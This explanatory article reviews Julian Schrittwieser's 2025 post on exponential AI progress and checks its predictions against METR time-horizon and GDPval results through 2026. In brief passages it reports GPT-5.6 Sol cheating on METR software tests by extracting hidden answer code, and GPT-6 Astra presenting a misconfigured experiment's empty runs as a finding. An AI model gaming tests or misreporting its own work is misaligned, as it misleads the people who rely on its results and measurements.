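# Julian Schrittwieser's "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again": the argument, the rebuttals and the record so far

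## What the post says, and who wrote it

"Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" is a short blog post about the pace of AI progress. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published it on his personal website on 27 September 2025. He claims that public commentators were underestimating AI much as they had underestimated Covid-19 in early 2020, because both times they looked at the current level and ignored the rate of growth. His evidence is two published measurements. One comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, especially on long software tasks. The other is GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from work tasks in 44 occupations. He ends with three predictions, the first due by mid-2026 and the last by the end of 2027.

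In September 2025 many commentators were calling AI a "bubble", and many were also saying that the models had reached a plateau, meaning that they had stopped improving much. These are separate claims. In a bubble, investors pay more for companies than the companies will ever earn back, which can happen even when the technology works well, as it did with the internet around 2000. Schrittwieser begins with the talk of a bubble, but nearly all of his argument concerns the plateau. Announcing the essay on X, he explained that as a researcher at a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable models, he was "often surprised by how unaware of current AI progress public discussions are".

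### The author

Schrittwieser is Austrian. He spent ten years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and moved to Anthropic in October 2024. At DeepMind he worked on a line of game-playing programs that began with AlphaGo, which beat professional players at the board game Go in 2016. AlphaZero later learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from scratch. *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) then described a program that mastered those games and a set of Atari video games without being told the rules. Schrittwieser is the first of the paper's twelve authors. He later worked on AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, and on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for Google's Gemini models.

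This history may explain some of his impatience with sceptics. On The Stack Overflow Podcast, well before he wrote the post, he recalled that AlphaGo had beaten professionals "many years before many people expected this". In *Julian Schrittwieser*, a short profile of himself, he calls AGI (AI with general abilities at or above the human level) probably the most impactful advance of our lifetime.

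Schrittwieser also has a stake in the conclusion. Anthropic sells AI models, and Kahn put the company's value at $183 billion in a Fortune profile, *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*. A valuation like that depends on the models continuing to improve, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 is among the best performers in the post. His stake is a reason to look carefully at which numbers he chose, how far he extends them, and anything he reports from inside the company that outsiders cannot check. It is not a reason to doubt the numbers themselves, since they were produced by METR and by OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

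### The argument

Schrittwieser opens with a comparison to Covid-19. He recalls that simply extending past trends had made the scale and timing of the pandemic obvious, yet politicians, journalists and most commentators kept treating it "as a remote possibility or a localized phenomenon". PPC Land, a marketing news site, quoted this passage in its report on the post.

The comparison depends on how exponential growth behaves. A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period, and its doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with METR's Beth Barnes, gives an example. AI models could at that point complete, half the time, a task that takes a human expert an hour. Seven months earlier the figure was roughly 30 minutes, and seven months before that it was 15. Someone who saw only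 the first rise of 15 minutes might expect another 15 in the second period. They would be wrong by just 15 minutes, but the error grows over time. Kucharski, in *Exponentially counterintuitive*, gives the rule of thumb that ten doublings make a thing about a thousand times larger. Starting from 15 minutes, ten doublings give about 250 hours, or six working weeks, while adding 15 minutes ten times gives two hours and 45 minutes.

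Schrittwieser then describes two mistakes. The first is to see that AI can write programs and design websites but still often gets things wrong, and to conclude that it will never do this work at a human level or will have only a minor effect. He finds this strange, given that a few years earlier a machine doing such things at all was "complete science fiction". The second is to chat with two successive models, notice little difference, and decide that progress has stopped. Chatting is a poor way to measure progress, because two models can answer an everyday question equally well when only one of them can finish a long programming task.

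So he turns to measurements from METR, whose researchers estimate a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which they predict the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR first published this trend, the leading model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, at about an hour. Sonnet 3.7 was seven months old when Schrittwieser wrote, and he saw that he could now test the trend. If it had held, the best models should have reached two hours. He concluded from METR's updated chart that they had slightly passed it, naming Opus 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. This is a fair check, because METR had drawn its line before those models came out, but it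 covers only one doubling.

Schrittwieser cites GDPval to answer a possible objection that software is a special case. Engineers at AI companies know programming better than any other work, and may well have made their models unusually good at it. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote GDPval's 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations in nine industries. Graders compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. GPT-5 came close to the experts, and Opus 4.1 came closer. Schrittwieser praised OpenAI for publishing a test on which a rival's model beat its own.

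Schrittwieser acknowledges that OpenAI's own models, plotted over time, could appear to be levelling off. He attributes this mostly to GPT-5 being a consumer product, because Opus 4.1, an earlier release, scored higher. That explanation is plausible, though he offers no separate evidence for it. He also points out that Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on GDPval than the benchmark scores in their launch announcements would suggest. This is a reason to trust tests built from real work over the usual leaderboards, but it also shows that improvement on one test need not mean improvement on another.

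Schrittwieser concludes that after years of steady exponential improvement across many industries "it would be extremely surprising if these improvements suddenly stopped". METR can draw its chart on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the task length by the same amount, so steady doubling makes a straight line. Schrittwieser writes that extending straight lines on graphs will probably give a better picture of the future than most "experts" can, and adds that he includes people with real expertise in the field. For a fuller account of what might follow, he recommends a report on AI in 2030 by the research group Epoch AI, and *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

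### The three predictions

The forecasts that he draws from these trends are as follows.

1. Models will be able to work autonomously for full days (eight working hours) by mid-2026.
2. At least one model will match human experts' performance across many industries before the end of 2026.
3. By the end of 2027, models will frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

Kucharski, writing about Covid-19, recommends this habit of recording what one expects and later comparing it with what happened. Schrittwieser's predictions have clear dates, but the rest of their wording is open to argument, so whoever scores them has to decide how to interpret it.

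The first prediction does not give a success rate. METR's usual figure is for tasks that a model completes half the time, and few employers would say that a worker who fails half their assignments can work a full day alone. It is also unclear whether the eight hours are the time a human expert would need, which is what METR counts, or the time the model spends running, which may be very different. Since Schrittwieser is extrapolating METR's trend, he probably means a 50% time horizon of eight hours, but his wording would also fit a model that worked on its own for eight hours of clock time.

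On the natural reading, the date he predicts is a little earlier than the trend he cites implies. Going from two hours to eight takes two doublings, or fourteen months at seven months each. Counting from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, that gives October 2026, or somewhat earlier if the best models had already passed two hours. Reaching eight hours by the end of June 2026 would require a doubling time of about five and a half months. This prediction was therefore not quite as conservative as he suggested when he called his extrapolation relatively conservative.

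"Many industries" in the second prediction presumably refers to GDPval, where parity would mean that graders preferred the expert's work no more often than the model's. But Schrittwieser did not tie the prediction to that test, and someone who thinks GDPval leaves out most of what professionals do could reasonably require more than parity on it. The third prediction is the loosest. When he wrote, Opus 4.1 was already near parity with the experts on GDPval, so graders preferred its work or rated it equal in a large share of comparisons. If that counts as frequently outperforming experts on many tasks, there was little left to predict. The prediction is much bolder if it means that models will usually beat experts over a broad range of work.

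Retellings changed the wording of the predictions in ways that affect how they are scored. PPC Land turned each "will" into a "may" or a "could", and moved the third deadline from the end of 2027 to "by 2027". Learning Library's *AI’s Exponential Rise Defies Bubble Narrative*, the transcript of a favourable video by a commentator called Nate, predicts AI "routinely exceeding human experts" by the end of 2027, but omits the original's restriction to many tasks.

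### How the post spread

The post reached readers well beyond AI research. It set off a long argument on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where many objected that exponential growth tends to flatten out, as the spread of Covid-19 itself did. PPC Land covered the post for people who work in advertising, with some caveats about how tidy the test tasks are. It wrongly says that Schrittwieser worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, helped invent training from human feedback and led the development of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. None of this matches his own account of his career.

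Nate's twenty-minute video repeats the argument enthusiastically but imprecisely. It opens with the claim that there are "18 months until 10x productivity", a forecast that does not appear in the post. It also says models go from 15-minute tasks to two-hour tasks in seven months, but that is three doublings, which take 21 months at the rate Schrittwieser used. Nate thinks the most important part of the thesis is that researchers inside the companies can see progress that outsiders cannot. That may be true, but the post does not depend on it, since every figure Schrittwieser used was public.

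Schrittwieser gave an insider's view in October 2025, when he discussed the post with Matt Turck, host of the MAD Podcast. According to *Quote*, a page on the interview by the consultancy Global Advisors, he called the talk of a bubble "very divorced from what was happening in frontier labs" and reported no slowdown. He allowed that company valuations in the wider industry might be something of a bubble, but said the leading labs had real revenue. The conversation later went beyond the essay to Move 37, a move AlphaGo played in 2016 that expert commentators first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. In Nate's retelling, Schrittwieser expects something comparable in science, perhaps a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, in 2027 or 2028.

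He also gave a faster rate of progress than the post, which had relied on METR's doubling time of seven months. Global Advisors quote him as saying that the length of task a model can do entirely on its own doubles "every three to four months". Starting from two-hour tasks, doubling every seven months gives tasks of about six and a half hours after a year. Doubling every four months gives 16 hours, and every three months gives 32.

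The faster figure has a basis in METR's work, since its researchers had suggested that the trend might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, they had only six data points, and a later METR update put the figure for recent models at about three and a half months. In October 2025, Schrittwieser was therefore quoting a rate that was consistent with the public evidence but not yet established. He may also have been relying on what he saw at work, which listeners could not check.

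Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sounded less sure. In *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*, The Decoder reported Amodei as saying that staff had doubted every year that the pace could last and had been wrong each time, but that the company did not know the future and could be wrong to expect the pace to continue. Amodei also said that even if the models keep improving, companies may be slow to use them for "human reasons": procurement drags, people take time to change how they work, and often nobody has decided what the model is for. Schrittwieser expected AI to spread widely through the economy in 2026, but neither of his two measurements tracks these obstacles.

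## The first measurement: how long a task AI can complete

Schrittwieser's first prediction, that AI would be able to work autonomously for full days by mid-2026, extends METR's trend in time horizons. METR's researchers estimate time horizons from a set of tasks, the time humans take to complete them and a fitted curve. Whether the prediction came true depends partly on how they make these estimates.

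### How METR estimates a time horizon

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For its March 2025 paper, METR combined two collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, with 66 new, shorter ones. A task might be to write a function, or to train a program that sorts images into categories. Each one is self-contained, and software marks the result.

METR then hires people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, who generally get the same instructions as the AI and work as quickly as they can. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. Because these people have never seen the project before,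 a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Next, the AI model attempts each task six times, with tools for running code and limits on its time and output. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, which METR normally counts as failure.

For each model, METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success, p, to the number of minutes, t, that a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the formula as:

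log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The number α describes how well the model does on a one-minute task, and β describes how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. At 50% success the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the odds are four to one, and the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor that depends only on β. If β is 0.6, each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about 45%, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. That is roughly the ratio in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the original version of the paper behind Schrittwieser's post.

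According to METR, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours is somewhere between one that can do half of all two-hour tasks and one that has an even chance on each of them. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So running the model again after a failure often won't help.

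The last step is to plot the best models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fit a straight line. The line's slope gives the doubling time, which is the seven months that Schrittwieser used. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth is a finding rather than an assumption built into the formula.

### Schrittwieser's check, and the date it implies

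Schrittwieser started from Claude Sonnet 3.7, with a task length of about an hour. METR put GPT-5, released five and a half months later, at two hours and 17 minutes. That is about 1.3 doublings, which is faster than the trend. He named three models as having passed two hours, but only GPT-5 had. METR estimated an hour and 54 minutes for Opus 4.1 and an hour and 49 minutes for Grok 4.

The check is also weaker than it looks from these figures. METR's 95% confidence interval was 28 to 94 minutes for Sonnet 3.7 and 68 minutes to almost five hours for GPT-5, so the two overlap. Models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable than one would judge from the separate intervals. Even so, one comparison over a few months could not show whether the doubling time was four months or seven.

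That difference mattered for the prediction. Eight hours is 1.8 doublings from GPT-5's exact figure, which is slightly over two hours. Counting from August 2025, models that doubled their horizon every seven months would reach eight hours in late August 2026, about two months after Schrittwieser's deadline. If the doubling time were four months, they would get there in mid-March. There was already some evidence for a faster rate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated that horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and around 210 historically. At 135 days, the best models would reach eight hours in early April 2026.

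### What happened in 2026

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number taking eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to three hours and 34 minutes. Schrittwieser's prediction was therefore safer than the earlier estimate implied. When he wrote, the best models were only 1.2 doublings short of eight hours, and even doubling every seven months, they would have reached it by mid-April.

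Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February. METR first estimated its horizon at 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its curve fitting. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected estimate as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March thought this much too low.

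The interval was so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest in the set. METR's David Rein told Understanding AI that people should take METR's warnings about noise literally. The Understanding AI article concluded that the apparent speed-up of the previous few months might be a statistical artefact.

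In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

| Model | METR's estimate published | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | January 2026 (revised) | 1 hour | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
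| GPT-5 | January 2026 (revised) | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 (revised) | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable above 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, with cheating counted as failure | 5 to 40 hours |

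The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR treated cheating, which means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR (2026) found a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, but the interval is wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks are left with no data. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement.

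On 20 November, METR published a new version of the measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes far longer tasks, as well as open-ended tasks that need judgment, and models do worse on the open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months since GPT-5, the best would have been between 10 and 17 hours, depending on which of METR's two GPT-5 figures is the starting point. The speed-up therefore looks real, although the change of tasks may account for part of it.

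Press accounts of this update have misreported the history. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), for example, gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months. It was seven months, and about four months is METR's later estimate for the period since 2023.

### Did the first prediction come true?

On the most natural reading of Schrittwieser's prediction, a 50% time horizon of eight hours, it came true about four months early. The interval for Opus 4.6 starts below eight hours, so the February estimate alone is not conclusive, but the May result for Mythos Preview leaves much less doubt. Results on individual tasks are consistent with this. METR's set had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably, according to Cotra.

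Schrittwieser wrote that models would "work autonomously for full days", but METR says a time horizon does not measure how long an AI can work on its own. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model may need only an hour or two to do a day's worth of human work. METR also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job, because most jobs depend on background knowledge and other people, and have goals that no program can score.

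Reliability is a further problem, because the horizons are far shorter at 80% success. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* when METR published it. Opus 4.6's was just over an hour in METR's first estimate, before the correction. The 80% horizon appears to be even shorter on companies' own research work. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR-based estimates at 80% are 33 times what OpenAI measures internally.

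METR's Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, explained in January 2026 why the 80% figures can be too low. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit short and long tasks separately. When a model starts to solve a few very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, which can lower the model's 80% horizon even if it has become no worse at short tasks. The figure of an hour for Opus 4.6 may be an underestimate for this reason.

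Outside METR's tests, AI agents had by March written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run), either of which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra stresses that these projects were very well specified and the results imperfect. So by mid-2026 a model could do a day's work alone if someone had defined the task precisely and could tolerate frequent failure. An employer would probably expect more from the phrase "work autonomously for full days", and METR's results do not show that models had met that standard.

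### Criticisms of the graph

The criticisms that follow are about METR's graph in general and not about Schrittwieser's post, but his first prediction depends on the graph.

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR Graph* (January 2026), criticizes METR's figures for how long the tasks take people. The evidence for these times is thin. Nguyen and Fithian report that people typically made about four attempts at each task, and that for 29% of tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's figure. The problem is worst for long tasks, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 that take eight hours or more. Kwa replies that the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even quite large errors in the times would barely change the doubling time. This is convincing for the trend since 2019, but less so for the recent speed-up, which depends on the longest tasks. Kwa acknowledges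 this, citing his colleague Tom Cunningham's point that if METR has consistently misjudged how long those tasks take, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing critics of the claims made for AI, objected in 2025 that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Nguyen and Fithian find that within METR's tasks, human time predicts success strongly overall. The objection is stronger for other kinds of tasks. Kwa writes that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen badly. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test built from paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model could do it, although price should roughly reflect hours of work. Kwa does not know why. Schrittwieser could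 reasonably extend the trend for self-contained software tasks, but his claim that "models will be able to work autonomously" is not limited to those tasks.

Another complaint is that the results depended on too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, which the user shash42 posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025, pointed out that the best models of that year had horizons between one and four hours, and that METR had very few tasks of that length. A company could therefore raise its score by training its models on similar tasks, without making them better at much else. The January revision largely supported the complaint about the number of tasks, since changing the tasks moved GPT-5's estimate by more than half. It also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, while the figure since 2019 stayed at 196. The long-term trend is solid, but the size of the recent acceleration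 depends partly on which tasks METR chose.

The worry about training is harder to dismiss. Kwa concedes that companies can train a model on any task that software can mark, and that it is hard for METR to write such tasks without overestimating how well models do in practice. This would inflate the measured horizons. If companies have been doing more of this training over time, it would also exaggerate how fast the horizons grow, and the data on the graph cannot rule that out.

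Kwa's main complaint is that people read the numbers too precisely. METR had originally put Claude Opus 4.5 at four hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from under two hours to more than 20, and Kwa admitted to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Small differences between models therefore mean little. Kwa still defends the slope of the long-run trend, one doubling every six to seven months. To his credit, Schrittwieser relies mostly on that slope, but his first prediction also depends on the absolute task lengths being right.

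METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and fitted a flexible curve to METR's results for 26 models. They found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

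This mostly changes the estimates for models from the time of GPT-4, in 2023 and 2024. Schrittwieser's comparison begins at about an hour, where METR's assumption fits well. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, the results followed METR's line almost exactly. They warn that tasks longer than those METR had used might contain another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one. That possibility makes the latest figures, which depend on such tasks, harder to interpret.

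Other formulas give similar results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, then tried a curve in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the time a human needs. The two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. But the study treats these horizons as summaries of one benchmark, dependent on the choice of tasks and human times, rather than as fixed properties of a model.

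At the end of November, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the human times more directly in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, rerunning METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, which suggest that a task takes longer than the successful times imply, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also affect the doubling time.

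An error of that size could mean that the first prediction was wrong. Dividing by 2.3 lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to about five hours and the one for Mythos Preview, taken as 16 hours, to seven, both short of a working day. But a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which take a little over four months at the recent rate, so Schrittwieser would have been wrong about the date by a few months at most.

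## The second measurement: GDPval and tests on real work

METR's tasks are all technical, so we can't use the trend in time horizons to draw conclusions about the work of lawyers, nurses or sales managers. Schrittwieser's second prediction, that a model will match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026, is partly about such work. GDPval is the only evidence in his post from outside software, and the prediction depends almost entirely on it.

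### How OpenAI built and graded the test

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers work from the nine industries that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each industry, it includes up to five mostly digital occupations, those with the largest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, classed at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with important and frequent tasks given more weight. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals based the test tasks on work they had done, and each task went through an average of five human reviews. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average, though half take four hours or less.

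Patwardhan and colleagues' 2026 conference poster, also titled *GDPval*, includes one task in full. The model acts as a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where new and prospective members can stay on the property while they buy or build a house. It must write the procedure staff will follow to enter these reservations, as a branded PDF with screenshots. It gets one file listing the steps and another containing the screenshots. A professional has already produced their own version. OpenAI runs each model three times, and three graders from the occupation compare each result with the professional's without being told which is which. Each grader records a preference or a tie and explains it in writing, so each model gets nine verdicts on this task. Since the files already contain the facts, graders will presumably care a lot about how clear and well laid out the PDF is.

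Each comparison took a grader over an hour on average, which is probably why OpenAI's headline charts cover only the 220 tasks it has made public, out of 1,320. That is five tasks per occupation, very few for judging how well a model does in any one of them. Two graders judging the same work agreed only about 71% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one picked a winner and the other called a tie. The blinding was also imperfect, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

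### What the scores say about the rate of progress

Graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons, so they preferred the professional's work slightly more than half the time. They rated GPT-5's work as good or better in about 39%. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) called GPT-5 a close second, which understates a gap of almost nine points.

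| Model | Released | GDPval win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 29.1% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 39% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |

Neither of Schrittwieser's measurements shows the years of exponential improvement across many industries that he describes. METR's data show exponential growth over six years, but only in software. GDPval covers many industries, but when he wrote, OpenAI's trend consisted of four of its own models, released on three dates over 15 months. A win-or-tie rate also cannot grow exponentially for long, because it cannot exceed 100%, and a single doubling would take Opus 4.1's rate to 95%.

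Patwardhan and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly linear, although Axios reported that the gains were accelerating. The rate rose by about two points a month from GPT-4o to o3 and about one point a month from o3 to GPT-5. With so few models, it is hard to claim more than a linear trend.

One way to defend the exponential is to measure performance in odds, which have no ceiling and which METR's formula also uses. The odds that a grader would rate the model's work at least as good as the expert's were one to seven for GPT-4o and about 2.4 to one for GPT-5.2. That is a 17-fold rise in 19 months, or a doubling roughly every four and a half months. Schrittwieser could have used the odds to argue that progress was fast, but hardly that it was steady, because they grew by less than a fifth between o3 and GPT-5 and then almost quadrupled in the next four months.

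### Was GPT-5 held back by its consumer focus?

Schrittwieser put the apparent levelling off between o3 and GPT-5 down to GPT-5's consumer focus, and cited Opus 4.1 in support. Opus 4.1 came out only two days before GPT-5. Its score shows that a better result was possible in August 2025, which is enough to rebut the claim that the whole field had stalled, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5 fell short.

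OpenAI's paper gives a more specific reason. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, though it failed to follow instructions less often than any other model. It did best on plain-text tasks, while Claude was ahead on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. OpenAI had run Claude through Anthropic's app so that it could use a new file-creation feature. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its layouts before submitting, the black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

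The next models' results partly supported Schrittwieser. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* presented that model as built for professional work and better at making spreadsheets and presentations, and the model's win-or-tie rate was 70.9%. So there was no plateau, and his guess about OpenAI's priorities may have been partly right. But if a company can gain 32 points in four months partly by focusing on office documents, the score depends a lot on what the company chose to train for, and such a large rise need not mean an equally large rise in general ability.

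### What GDPval leaves out

OpenAI acknowledges the test's limits. The model gets one attempt, with all the instructions and files it needs, and cannot ask questions or respond to feedback. The tasks exclude physical work and work that requires private personal data, a company's own software, communication with other people or much unwritten knowledge. The healthcare tasks, for example, therefore involve the documents that nurses and managers write.

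The researchers tested one of these limits by cutting the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mostly because it struggled to work out the context. Models also did best on tasks of under two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were usually judged better than people at software development, but did less well in occupations that require building relationships or guessing what a client really wants. So the worry that software is a special case partly applies to GDPval too.

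A win-or-tie rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. When OpenAI had other experts re-examine the work on which GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's New Benchmark Shows AI Does Knowledge Work 100X Faster and Cheaper* repeats the study's most quoted figure, which compares only the time and cost of producing the document and leaves out the work of catching such failures. If an expert reviews GPT-5's first attempt and redoes the work when it isn't good enough, the whole process is 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper than working without AI.

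### Tests on real work in 2026

GDPval scores have continued to rise, and by the time of the 2026 poster, several models scored above 50% and the best scored roughly 74%. OpenAI then reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* includes the heading "Professional outputs that match industry standards". Several groups have tested that sort of claim on messier work. Their results bear on Schrittwieser's prediction, though they were not replying to him.

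Epoch AI's researchers gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Unlike in GDPval, the models had to gather context for themselves. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

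A careful junior researcher would probably have noticed some of the mistakes. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented this as an important finding about those models. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered chart despite being given many examples of Epoch's house style. Hong repeated the test in November with newer models, and none of the six met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong, 2026).

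This is good evidence about one small research organisation, but 11 tasks there cannot show what happens across many industries. Epoch's standard is also stricter than GDPval's, because it asks whether the work is fit to use. GDPval's graders choose between two pieces of work, and can prefer one that an employer would still send back. Epoch had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably at the first try. If Epoch removes tasks that models can do, the remaining tasks will look harder to automate than the job as a whole.

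Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that GDPval is wrong to select occupations by their share of GDP. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. On their test of 11 such fields, the best model scores 12%. This shows how much difficult work remains, but *GDPx* gives no score for human experts, so it cannot show whether models match them. Their choice of fields is more useful for investing than for testing Schrittwieser's prediction, which is about breadth. For instance, they deliberately omit government, where the best models were already near parity with human experts on GDPval in 2025.

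OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's agents finish the tasks that its researchers give them. In October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, points out that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

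These figures imply a 50% time horizon of about three hours or a little less on OpenAI's own work, while in METR's tests the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. AI companies understand this kind of work better than any other, so a lack of attention to it can't explain the gap. In September, in an earlier instalment of *Research acceleration*, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

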